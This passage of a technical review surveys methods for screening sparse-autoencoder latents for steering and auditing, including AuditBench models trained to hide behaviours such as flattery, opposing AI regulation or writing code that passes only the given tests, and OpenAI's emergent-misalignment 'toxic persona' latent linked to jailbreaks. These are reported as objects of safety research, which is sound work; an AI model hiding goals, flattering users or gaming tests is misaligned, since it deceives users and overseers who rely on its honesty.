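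To check the judge, a person read 191 texts from 25 labelled latents. Of the texts the judge marked as showing the effect, 90 per cent did (a precision of 0.90), and the judge found 98 per cent of all the texts that showed it (a recall of 0.98). A second person agreed with the first on 93 per cent of the texts.

These are good results for a narrow question. The annotators saw the judge's description of the effect, but not its decision on each text. They confirmed that the texts matched it, which is easier than finding the effect independently. The 25 latents had already passed, so the recall figure does not account for latents the judge wrongly rejected.

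### Judges find patterns in random directions

Danilov and colleagues also ran 50 random directions per layer through the same audition, each scaled to the peak activation of a real latent. The results show how little a consistent effect proves:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Random directions without a distinct effect, among those that passed | 69% | 77% | 85% |
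| Real latents without a distinct effect, among those that passed | 26% | 26% | 21% |

A large push in almost any direction changes the text, and a judge who must name the most coherent change will usually find one. The later labelling was stricter and required a distinct effect in at least four of the six groups. Some random directions still passed, with labels such as "melancholic", "grounded" and "burdens".

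None of the 86 random directions that passed brought out the assistant, while 15 of the 529 real latents did. If random directions had this effect as often as real latents at the same layer, we would expect about 3.5 of the 86 to show it, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 per cent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from layer 9. We would expect fewer than one case in the two deeper layers combined, so finding none there means little.

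A better test would settle the description first. The judge could write it from half of the prompts. A second judge, not told which texts were steered, could then look for that effect in steered and unsteered texts from the other half. A random direction may still pass, but only if it produces the same effect on new prompts.

### When a latent's input and output differ

Liu and colleagues' agent writes a separate description for each half of the audition and then explains how the two are related. To test the output description, it steers in texts where the latent fires and finds the tokens whose logits change most. The output score in their study is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens whose logits fell. This penalty discourages vague descriptions that would fit almost any token. (Arad and colleagues' output score,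 used as a filter earlier, is a different measure.)

Among 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both what they fire on and what they promote, the two descriptions meant the same thing for only 29.3 per cent. For 63.7 per cent, they differed but were clearly connected, as with a latent that fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". The other 7 per cent had no evident connection, including a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". These proportions are approximate, because two researchers who independently classified a sample of 40 latents agreed on only 70 per cent of them. Even so, a label based on activating texts will often misdescribe a latent's effect.

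Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agent's descriptions help choose latents for steering. They used 500 concept-latent pairs from AxBench, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A judge model used the descriptions and scores to estimate how well each latent would steer. They plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of pairs kept. The area under this curve is larger when a filter ranks the best latents first, and a strict filter can't score well just by dropping most concepts.

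With the new filter, the area was 30.5 per cent larger than with Arad and colleagues' output-score filter and 23.2 per cent larger than with no filter. The output-score filter therefore did about 6 per cent worse than no filter in this experiment, so the 23.2 per cent gain is the more useful figure. It corresponds to an average of about 0.17 instead of 0.14 on a scale that goes up to 2. The new filter also had an advantage because it could compare a latent's effects with the intended concept, while the output score only measures whether the latent promotes its own top tokens.

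The agent uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per latent, or 23 million for a shortlist of 30. That is practical for a final audition but far too much for a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

### Labels from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to get better labels from people instead of language models. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each post they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and predicted that the tag applies if that share exceeds a threshold. They then compared the predictions with the users' tags:

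$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions of the tag, false alarms and missed posts, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. With their setting of $\pi_0 = 0.001$, if a tag is on 1 per cent of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a missed post. The score therefore favours latents that fire heavily on posts mainly about the subject over those that respond to passing mentions.

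They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. They tested each pair on Gemma 2 9B with 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths, or 400 texts per pair. They used cross-validation to avoid choosing a strength and reporting its score on the same texts.

With labels from several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench study. Prompting was still better, so "outperform simple baselines" in the paper's full title overstates the results. The comparison with LoRA is uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts for which they had found the best latents, whereas LoRA's score came from the original benchmark's concepts. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them, so LoRA might have too.

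The result is still useful for a project that can choose among many concepts. Latents chosen by this method steered better than random ones even with their old, automatically written labels and without the output-score filter. The improvement therefore came partly from choosing better latents and partly from describing them better.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases in which the AxBench judge gave a text no points for a concept it clearly included. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than the model judge on some ratings. Such errors can lead to good latents being rejected, so the human check should include some of the judge's rejections.

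### Model-run filters in AuditBench

Sometimes nobody knows what behaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. An investigating agent then tried to identify the behaviour by chatting with the model, with or without an extra tool.

One tool gave the agent the labels of latents that fired on 50 general prompts. The researchers began with the 50 strongest latents at every token, far too many to read, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter them twice:

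- **Meaning:** It discarded latents whose labels described syntax or other low-level properties.
- **Coherence:** It rated how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens with a rating below 0.4.

Both filters use published labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the results. The coherence filter also relies on useful latents appearing among related ones, so it would discard a token where one revealing latent fires alongside 20 unrelated ones.

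Overall, the SAE tool gave little benefit for any type of trained model. It did help with one model that opposed AI regulation, where the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. But this was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, so the result is weak evidence that the filters work on new cases. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

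In another case, the filters kept a relevant latent but the agent failed to use it. One model wrote code that passed only the tests it had been given. The tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. An audition without a target can therefore fail even when the shortlist includes the right latent with a correct label.

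### People choosing latents to remove

The SHIFT procedure, from Marks and colleagues' 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, was an early success for human judgement. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender.

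Marks and colleagues used attribution to find 67 latents that influenced the classifier. They inspected each one and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession. On data where gender and profession were unrelated, accuracy rose from about 62 to 88 per cent. Retraining the classifier with those latents removed raised it to 93 per cent, about the same as training on balanced data.

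The people who chose the latents didn't need balanced examples, but they did need to know that gender was the likely problem. Gender was also easy to judge, because pronouns and women's names are obvious in the activating texts. The experiment shows that people can choose latents well when the unwanted concept is easy to see, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed with a subtler concept such as flattery, which isn't marked by particular words.

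### Side effects

A latent can pass both halves of the audition and still damage the model's other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a latent that would make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They started with the fewer than 100 latents that fired on at least two tokens of a single refusal. They then set candidates' activations to 12 while the model answered 250 test questions, and chose the latent that increased refusals most reliably.

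| | Unsteered | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

At a strength of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points for harmful requests and 35 for safe ones. The latent made the model refuse more often without improving how well it distinguished harmful requests from safe ones. A judge who read only the answers to harmful requests would have wrongly concluded that the latent worked.

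The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so excessive refusal does not obviously explain it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the latent may be entangled with general abilities. The strength of the clamping may also have caused the loss, because they held the latent at a high value on every token, including those where it would normally be inactive. Clamping random latents to the same value would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy fell as much, the cause would be mainly the intervention, not the choice of latent.

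A short safety instruction in the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy. It led to fewer refusals of harmful single-message requests than steering did, but it worked slightly better against attacks spread over several messages. Those attacks succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time with the instruction, 32.6 per cent with the latent at 12 and 55.9 per cent with neither. A latent meant for control should therefore be compared with a prompt as well as with the unsteered model.

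O'Brien and colleagues report that a 2024 Anthropic study of steering and social bias, by Durmus and colleagues, similarly found, with a different model and different benchmarks, that steering could produce the intended behaviour but also harm performance elsewhere. They also cite that study as finding that a description of when a latent fires does not always predict the effect of steering with it.

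Checking for this kind of damage takes much less work than the audition, since only the few latents that pass the audition need it. The experimenter should run the tests at the exact strength and token positions planned for use. The tests should include unrelated tasks and harmless prompts that resemble the target, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" for a refusal latent.

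## Complete screens and their counts at each stage

Two published screens include a count at every stage, so readers can trace where latents dropped out. In OpenAI's persona study, researchers narrowed 2.1 million latents to ten that control misaligned behaviour. In a 2026 study of multiple-choice questions, researchers tested 55 latents and found none that reliably corrected wrong answers.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

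A model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice, such as false health information, can become malicious on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for latents in GPT-4o that control it:

1. They fine-tuned nine copies of the model, eight on obviously wrong advice in different subjects and one on insecure code.
2. They averaged every latent's activation over 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average increase.
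3. They steered the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, chose the highest that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

At one completion per prompt, the fourth step adds 26,400 completions to the third step's 44,000. The numbers 1,000, 40 and 10 are limits on how many latents to keep, not the results of a test, so the eleventh latent may have been nearly as effective as the tenth.

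Of the final ten latents, the four strongest ranked 10th, 31st, 55th and 89th by increase in activation, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. None came from the last 400 places on the list of 1,000, so a longer list would probably have added few strong latents of this kind. A limit of 200 would have kept the four strongest but lost the other six.

The ranking required prompts that already revealed the misalignment, so Wang and colleagues repeated it on examples from the fine-tuning data. The four strongest latents again ranked in the top 100, but two of the other six fell out of the top 1,000.

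They interpreted the latents after steering, so an unpromising label could not rule a latent out. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a villain. Its peak activation distinguished these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering with the latent made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

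Steering the original model with this latent also lowered the log-loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the good-advice datasets. Activating the latent is therefore one way for the model to fit bad advice, which may explain why fine-tuning amplifies it.

The ten latents have different effects. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. The selection relied on a single misalignment score, which hides this difference.

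The selection procedure did not include matched random latents. The 960 candidates that had less effect at the same strength are a partial substitute. As another check, subtracting the ten latents' directions reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

### The thousand latents that fell most

In the follow-up, OpenAI selected the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning and tested whether adding each latent's direction to the misaligned models would restore good behaviour. The ten most effective latents included several for practical advice, two for answers in question-and-answer texts and one for sad news.

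The strongest latent was the one whose activation had fallen most. Steering with it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. It fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Two common filters might have removed it. A limit on the share of texts in which a latent fires would probably exclude it, because every assistant reply begins with that marker. Leaving special tokens out of the averages would have excluded the marker, where the latent is most active.

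Many of the ten had little effect when OpenAI subtracted their directions from the original model. A screen that tested only whether latents could make a healthy model misbehave would therefore have rejected them, even if they had been shortlisted. To find latents that protect against a behaviour, researchers have to start from a model that shows it.

The limit of 1,000 was probably too low this time. Two of the ten latents ranked 860th and 950th, so useful latents were still turning up close to the cut-off.

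### Replications on open models

In an early replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers subtracted the original model's average activation vector from the fine-tuned model's. They ranked a layer's 131,072 latents by the cosine similarity between this difference and each latent's decoder direction, and kept the top 200. This method can select a latent that never fires if its direction matches the change. It can also rank a latent highly only because its direction resembles that of another latent that changed.

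The researchers then used labels, steering tests and manual inspection to pick ten latents per model. Fine-tuning on good medical advice also raised the activation of many of these latents, though less than fine-tuning on bad advice did. Comparing a misaligned model only with the original therefore mixes the effect of bad advice with that of fine-tuning in general.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, separated the two effects by fine-tuning two copies of each model on the same subject, one on good advice and one on harmful advice, and ranking latents by the difference between the copies. They did this for four models and three subjects, and took the 200 largest rises and the 200 largest falls for each subject. Only 7 to 27 per cent of latents changed on the 44 prompts, so most of each dictionary had no score.

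They also reversed OpenAI's order by reading the labels before steering. They kept only latents whose labels suggested themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. This left 126 latents, of which 25 could make an aligned model misaligned when used for steering.

| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best latent | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
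|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column uses the study's detailed results, which are higher for Llama and Qwen than the figures in its summary. The steering figures are somewhat inflated because Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the most misalignment with no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

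As a control, they steered with 50 random latents per model from the same lists. The random latents' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.06 per cent on Gemma 2, 0.06 per cent on Llama and 0.20 per cent on Qwen. The averages for the latents chosen by reading labels were much higher, at 4.63, 2.22 and 3.28 per cent.

The same control limits how many useful latents selecting by label can have missed. The 50 random latents averaged less than 0.1 per cent on both Gemma 2 and Llama, so none reached 5 per cent, since a single one would have raised the average to at least 0.1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, none in 50 is compatible with a true share of up to 5.8 per cent, or about 12 latents in a list of 200. Selecting by label led to seven successful latents on Gemma 2 and four on Llama, so it may have missed more than it found.

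Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked latents whose labels have no obvious connection to misalignment. OpenAI's lists contain several such latents. A "first person narrative" latent was among the ten best at causing misalignment, and a "formal documentation" latent was among the ten best at suppressing it.

Within the lists of 200, the size of a latent's change did not predict its steering effect. Three of the four successful Llama latents and one of the five Qwen latents had also appeared in the early replication, even though it ranked latents differently.

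### The multiple-choice screen

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single letter, so they could measure each effect as a change in the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of questions. They presented each question in three prompt templates and with its options in several orders.

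They studied two layers per model and two SAEs per layer. If the SAEs have the usual 16,384 and 65,536 latents, the screen began with 327,680. The stages were as follows:

1. They trained probes on latent activations to predict wrong answers, narrow margins and related outcomes. They took up to 100 latents with the largest coefficients from each probe, which gave 81,304.
2. They kept latents with a low artifact-risk score and consistent evidence from at least two question sets. Each latent also had to fire on at least 100 prompts in one setting and on fewer than 95 per cent of prompts in every setting. This left 2,205.
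3. They ranked these by the strength of the evidence, with a penalty for artifact risk, and kept 300.
4. They kept 55 on the basis of direct logit attribution.
5. They edited each of the 55 separately on held-out questions.

The study's own count starts with the 81,304 latents left after the probes had removed three quarters of the total. A parallel screen covered latents that fire on the text of the right option or the strongest wrong one. It ended with 22 latents, but using them requires knowing the right answer.

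### The artifact-risk score

A latent can predict errors because it responds to the format of a question. For example, it may fire when the right answer is B, and the model may be worse at choosing B. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute four scores for each latent:

- The option-letter score compares different orders of the same question's options. It is the share of the remaining variation in activation that depends on which letter is right.
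- The template score compares different templates while the question and the order of its options stay the same.
- The answer-order score is the share of the latent's variation that occurs when only the order of the options changes.
- The text score is the latent's strongest association with properties such as topic, length and vocabulary.

They convert each score to a percentile among the latents in the same setting and take the highest of the four:

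$$a_j = \max\{q_j^{\text{letter}},\ q_j^{\text{prompt}},\ q_j^{\text{order}},\ q_j^{\text{text}}\}$$

Risk is the maximum of a latent's percentiles, so a latent at the 90th percentile for option letters and the 10th for everything else has a risk of 0.9 and fails the 0.80 limit. Taking the maximum makes sense because one strong artifact is enough to explain why a latent predicts errors.

The problem with a percentile cutoff is that it rejects some latents even if none has a serious artifact. If the four percentiles were independent, only $0.8^4 = 41$ per cent of latents would pass in one setting. A latent with evidence from several settings has to pass in all of them, so only 17 per cent would pass with two independent settings. The scores are probably correlated, which would reduce the loss. But the rule still rejects a larger share of the latents that predict errors in many settings, which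 a researcher would most want to keep. An absolute threshold would avoid this.

The answer-order score can also penalise a good latent. Models sometimes change their answer when the options are reordered, so the activation of a latent that accurately tracked errors would have to change too.

Of the 55 latents that reached the final test, 26 still carried a tag for an artifact or a semantic pattern. A latent can be tagged because its risk is at least 0.70, because its description suggests formatting or a topic, or because it is dense. The 300 latents on the shortlist had an average risk of 0.712, which makes the number of tagged latents less surprising.

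### The attribution step

To choose among the 300 latents, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each one's direct logit attribution to the right letter relative to the strongest wrong letter, using the latent's highest activation in a group of tokens. A positive score means the latent favours the right answer. They kept latents whose score reached at least 1 and favoured the same side in at least three quarters of settings, with further limits on rank and average size. They also kept latents with large scores that changed direction between settings.

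This score is a questionable filter for latents that fire on the question or the options, because only the final token has a direct path to the answer. For earlier tokens, the score describes what the latent would do if it had the same activation at the end of the prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' formula also omits the model's final normalisation, so a score of 1 does not correspond to a change of one logit. They treat the score as a heuristic and rely on the interventions for causal evidence.

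### Selected latents against random ones

For each latent in each setting, they took the test prompts on which it was most active, up to ten, and made five separate edits: setting the activation to zero, setting it to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They made the same edits to random latents active in the same settings. The final column below shows latents chosen by a rival method, HalluSAE.

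| | Selected | Random | HalluSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options: mean size of margin shift | 0.187 | 0.146 | not tested |
| Question and options: wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% | not tested |
| Final token: mean size of margin shift | 0.154 | 0.237 | 1.760 |
| Final token: wrong answers corrected | 0.159% | 0.347% | 0.332% |

On question and option tokens, the selected latents shifted the margin by 0.041 more than the random ones, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.014 to 0.067. When each of the five edits is counted separately, the selected latents also corrected wrong answers about three times as often. But their 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a latent and a prompt, while the random latents' 8 corrections came from 8 combinations. If each combination is counted once, the correction rates are about 0.4 per cent for the selected latents and 0.3 per cent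 for the random ones. Edits to the selected latents also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

The advantage in margin also shrank, to 0.021 (interval −0.006 to 0.048), when Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size, activation frequency and other differences, although it remained clear for option tokens alone. The adjustment may be incomplete because they measured each edit in units of the latent's own standard deviation, so latents with more variable activations received larger edits in absolute terms. The attribution step tends to select strongly active latents, which may also be more variable.

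At the final token, the random latents had larger effects than the selected ones, perhaps partly because of the artifact filter. If the model is often right, a latent that pushes it towards "B" will tend to fire when B is the right answer. The option-letter score counts this as an artifact, so the filter tends to remove latents that directly influence the answer. If the random latents did not have to pass the same filter, they were more likely to include such latents.

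### The comparison with HalluSAE

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) developed the rival method to detect false answers from Gemma-2-9B. They chose layers 23 to 35, where the latent activations for true and false answers diverged most. They then ranked the latents in those layers by the same attribution formula, with the sign reversed, and trained a classifier on the top 100. They describe these as 0.076 per cent of 131,072 latents, but the 13 layers have about 1.7 million latents in total, so the share is about 0.006 per cent.

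The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on test questions from the same source and 0.80 on a different set. A classifier using 100 random latents from the same layers scored 0.76 and 0.68. Chen and colleagues call the selected latents mechanistically responsible for false answers. These scores are evidence that the latents are useful for detection, but attribution only estimates their effect on the output.

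When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their own models and questions, selecting latents by attribution hardly helped. The average AUROC was 0.775 with the selected latents and 0.761 with random ones. This was not a full replication, because they used their own layers instead of repeating the search for the best layers.

The classifiers used 711 latents in total, and 95.5 per cent of these exceeded the artifact limit in every setting where the method had selected them. None was on Nourbakhsh and colleagues' own shortlist of 300. A high failure rate is expected because the method selects latents that favour one answer letter over another at the final token.

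Edits to the HalluSAE latents shifted the margin about 11 times as much as edits to the selected ones, but corrected no more answers than edits to random latents. The typical HalluSAE latent was active in 58 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the other two groups, so some of the difference in effect may come from how often the latents are active. The result is still a useful check on the artifact filter, because most of the HalluSAE latents failed it.

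### The screens compared

The table also includes SAE-Steering, the keyword-based method described earlier.

| Screen | Latents at the start | Filter before the causal test | Causal test | Survivors | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 1,000 largest rises | Steering the original model | 10 | Opposite steering in misaligned models |
| OpenAI follow-up | 2.1 million | 1,000 largest falls | Steering misaligned models | 10 | Opposite steering in the original model |
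| Early Llama and Qwen replication | 131,072 per layer | 200 closest to the mean difference | Steering on two-option questions | 10 per model, picked by hand | Model fine-tuned on good advice |
| Vetter and colleagues | 131,072 or 262,144 per layer | 200 rises and 200 falls per subject, then labels: 126 | Steering aligned models | 25 | 50 random latents per model from the same lists |
| SAE-Steering | 65,536 per model | Keywords: 143 and 357 | Steering | About 87 and 186 | Equally long lists from an activation ranking |
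| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 327,680 | Probes, artifact risk, ranking and attribution: 55 | Zeroing, averaging and amplifying | No reliable correctors | Random active latents |
| Chen and colleagues | About 1.7 million | Attribution: 100 | None in the selection | 100, for detection | 100 random latents |

The survivor counts cannot be compared as success rates, because each OpenAI screen kept the ten top-ranked latents, while the replication kept all 25 latents that could cause misalignment.

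### Labels before or after steering

Reading labels first reduces the amount of steering needed. Vetter and colleagues graded 240 answers per latent at each strength. At that rate, steering with every candidate in a layer, up to 1,200, would take up to 288,000 answers for a single strength, compared with 7,200 for 30 latents. But a first sweep could use fewer answers per latent. With OpenAI's 44 prompts, testing all 1,200 candidates would take 52,800 answers, and the researcher could then read the labels of those that had an effect. Steering first takes more computing time but doesn't lose latents with misleading labels.

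A quick sweep at one strength can miss latents that work only at another. In the multiple-choice study, the selected latents' average margin shift on question and option tokens rose from 0.164 to 0.268 as the edit grew from one to four standard deviations, but the shift increased steadily in only 52 per cent of latent-prompt pairs. OpenAI's first sweep used one strength for all 1,000 latents, so it could have dropped some that work only at another strength. Testing two strengths would double the compute and catch some of these.

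### Grouping before the causal test

None of these selection procedures grouped similar latents before testing them. Six of OpenAI's ten latents relate to sarcasm, directly or loosely. Wang and colleagues compared their decoder directions after the selection and found them more similar than those of random latents, though not identical, so the ten latents represent fewer than ten separate ideas.

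Duplication may be worse in the multiple-choice study because each layer had two SAEs. Both decompose the same activations, so one concept can appear in each SAE and count as two latents. Comparing decoder directions across the two SAEs would reveal many such pairs.

Grouping first would also catch latents that can replace each other. Every member should then be tested separately, because the group's result alone does not show which of them matter, as with the 26 self-correction latents in Llama.

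### Filters that belong before the ranking

Some filters have to come before the causal ranking because they remove latents that would distort it. One such filter excludes latents aligned with the first principal component. Delisle and Tan compared it with retraining the SAE on activations without that component, and on GPT-2 the top 50 latents had almost the same mean ablation effect either way. The filter needs no retraining and leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged.

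A poor first ranking can also fill the shortlist with useless latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) screened four SAEs on Pythia models, first ranking latents by how often they fired. Every latent this ranking returned as most interpretable had "the" as its top token. The paper then ranked latents by enrichment, a measure of how concentrated a latent's activity is, and took the top 150 from each SAE.

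The artifact-risk score is different because it measures the suspicion that a latent is an artifact. A latent with a high score may still have the effect the project needs, and removing it before the intervention leaves that effect untested. A researcher who can run more interventions should record the score, test the latent anyway and use the score to interpret the result.

Researchers who change the order or the filters after seeing the results also need to test the revised screen on texts that played no part in the revision. In the Pythia screen, the 600 selected latents scored 0.46 on the ablation test, against 0.07 for controls with similar firing rates. After seeing this result, the researchers improved the design by making it stricter. They subtracted only the latent's own contribution instead of erasing everything along its decoder direction, and they used three controls per latent,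 matched on average activation as well as firing rate.

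## Checking the survivors and estimating what was missed

The latents that survive a screen have the best scores, and those scores are always partly due to luck. Checking these latents again takes little compute because few are left. Estimating how many useful latents the screen discarded takes more work because the researcher has to go back and examine the rejected latents.

### Why the best scores shrink

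Earlier examples showed how useless latents can get high scores by chance. Latents that do have an effect also tend to look stronger than they are when they come top of a ranking. Suppose the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the errors from the choice of prompts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and both are roughly normal. A latent with a measured effect of $E$ then has an expected true effect of

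$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,E$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1 logits, a measured effect of 0.4 implies a true effect of about 0.2. With twice as many prompts, the same measurement would imply 0.27.

Every further choice adds to the bias. If 15 steering strengths were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would look, on average, about 5 points better than it is. Choosing among layers, SAEs or scoring rules after seeing the results has the same effect.

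In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. For each task they picked the probe with the best validation score and reported its score on separate test data. When they added probes trained on SAE latents to the options, the SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. The extra option could lower performance because the validation scores were inexact. They point out that SAEs could have seemed to win if they had picked the best of many SAEs by its test score.

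### Fresh data and reworded prompts

Testing on fresh data rules out latents that scored well by chance, but not those that rely on surface cues shared by texts from one source. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

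Changing the form of the texts is a harder test. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, where it never fired on the phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed eight such altered test sets, and the SAE probes often did worse on them than ordinary logistic regression. They then removed latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task, which raised scores in two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the scores had dropped. The main problem seems to have been latents that were relevant but too narrow.

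It is best to change one thing at a time (the wording, the language, the order of the options or the source) so that a failure can be traced to that change. Both the activation statistics and the causal test need to be repeated, because the name latents in GPT-2 kept firing on reworded prompts but lost much of their effect.

A surviving latent's apparent mistakes are also worth checking, because the labels may be wrong. One latent from a million-latent SAE fires on ungrammatical sentences, but its AUROC on a standard grammar dataset was only 0.76. Many of its false positives were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as correct. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels, though the majority can be wrong too. On the disputed sentences, this one latent was more accurate than a probe on 128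 latents, and that probe was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. This is probably because a single latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels.

### A second SAE

Another useful check is to rerun the screen on an SAE that differs only in its random seed, which sets the random numbers training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two such SAEs share. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

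Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. The overlap fell with SAE width and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

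A missing counterpart is therefore weak evidence against a latent. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were interpretable, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A latent that steers the model does so whether or not another SAE contains it. Agreement between seeds matters much more for a claim about the model itself, for example that it represents flattery with exactly ten units. Since 42 per cent of all latents have a counterpart, finding one for four survivors out of ten is no better than chance, so the report of a seed check should include the base rate.

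Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so two SAEs from that collection are not independent, and their agreement may come partly from the shared seed. An SAE of a different width is also a useful comparison, but a wider one may have split the latent into several, so one-to-one matching works poorly. A better test is whether a small group of latents in the other SAE fires on the same texts and has the same effect.

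Can training make latents more stable? Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that were common to three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. (That "under 2 per cent" is so far below Paulo and Belrose's figures, even allowing for the third seed, that anyone relying on a base rate should measure it on their own SAE.)

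Much of the rise in the share of stable latents comes from having fewer live latents. In the setting with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 alive. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, and 2 per cent of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of stable latents may not have doubled. Steering success also rose, from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent, but these rates count only latents for which a model could write a valid description. All 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had one, against 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If the other 115 count as failures, success was 8.0 per cent, and the difference from 6.3 could be due to chance. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't test this by comparing the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents.

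Massive activations can also spoil a seed comparison, so the filter for latents aligned with the first principal component should come before it.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary of 70,000 latents will contain something that correlates with almost any concept, even if training has found nothing meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training partly random SAEs. One version freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains everything else. Another freezes the encoder instead. A third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

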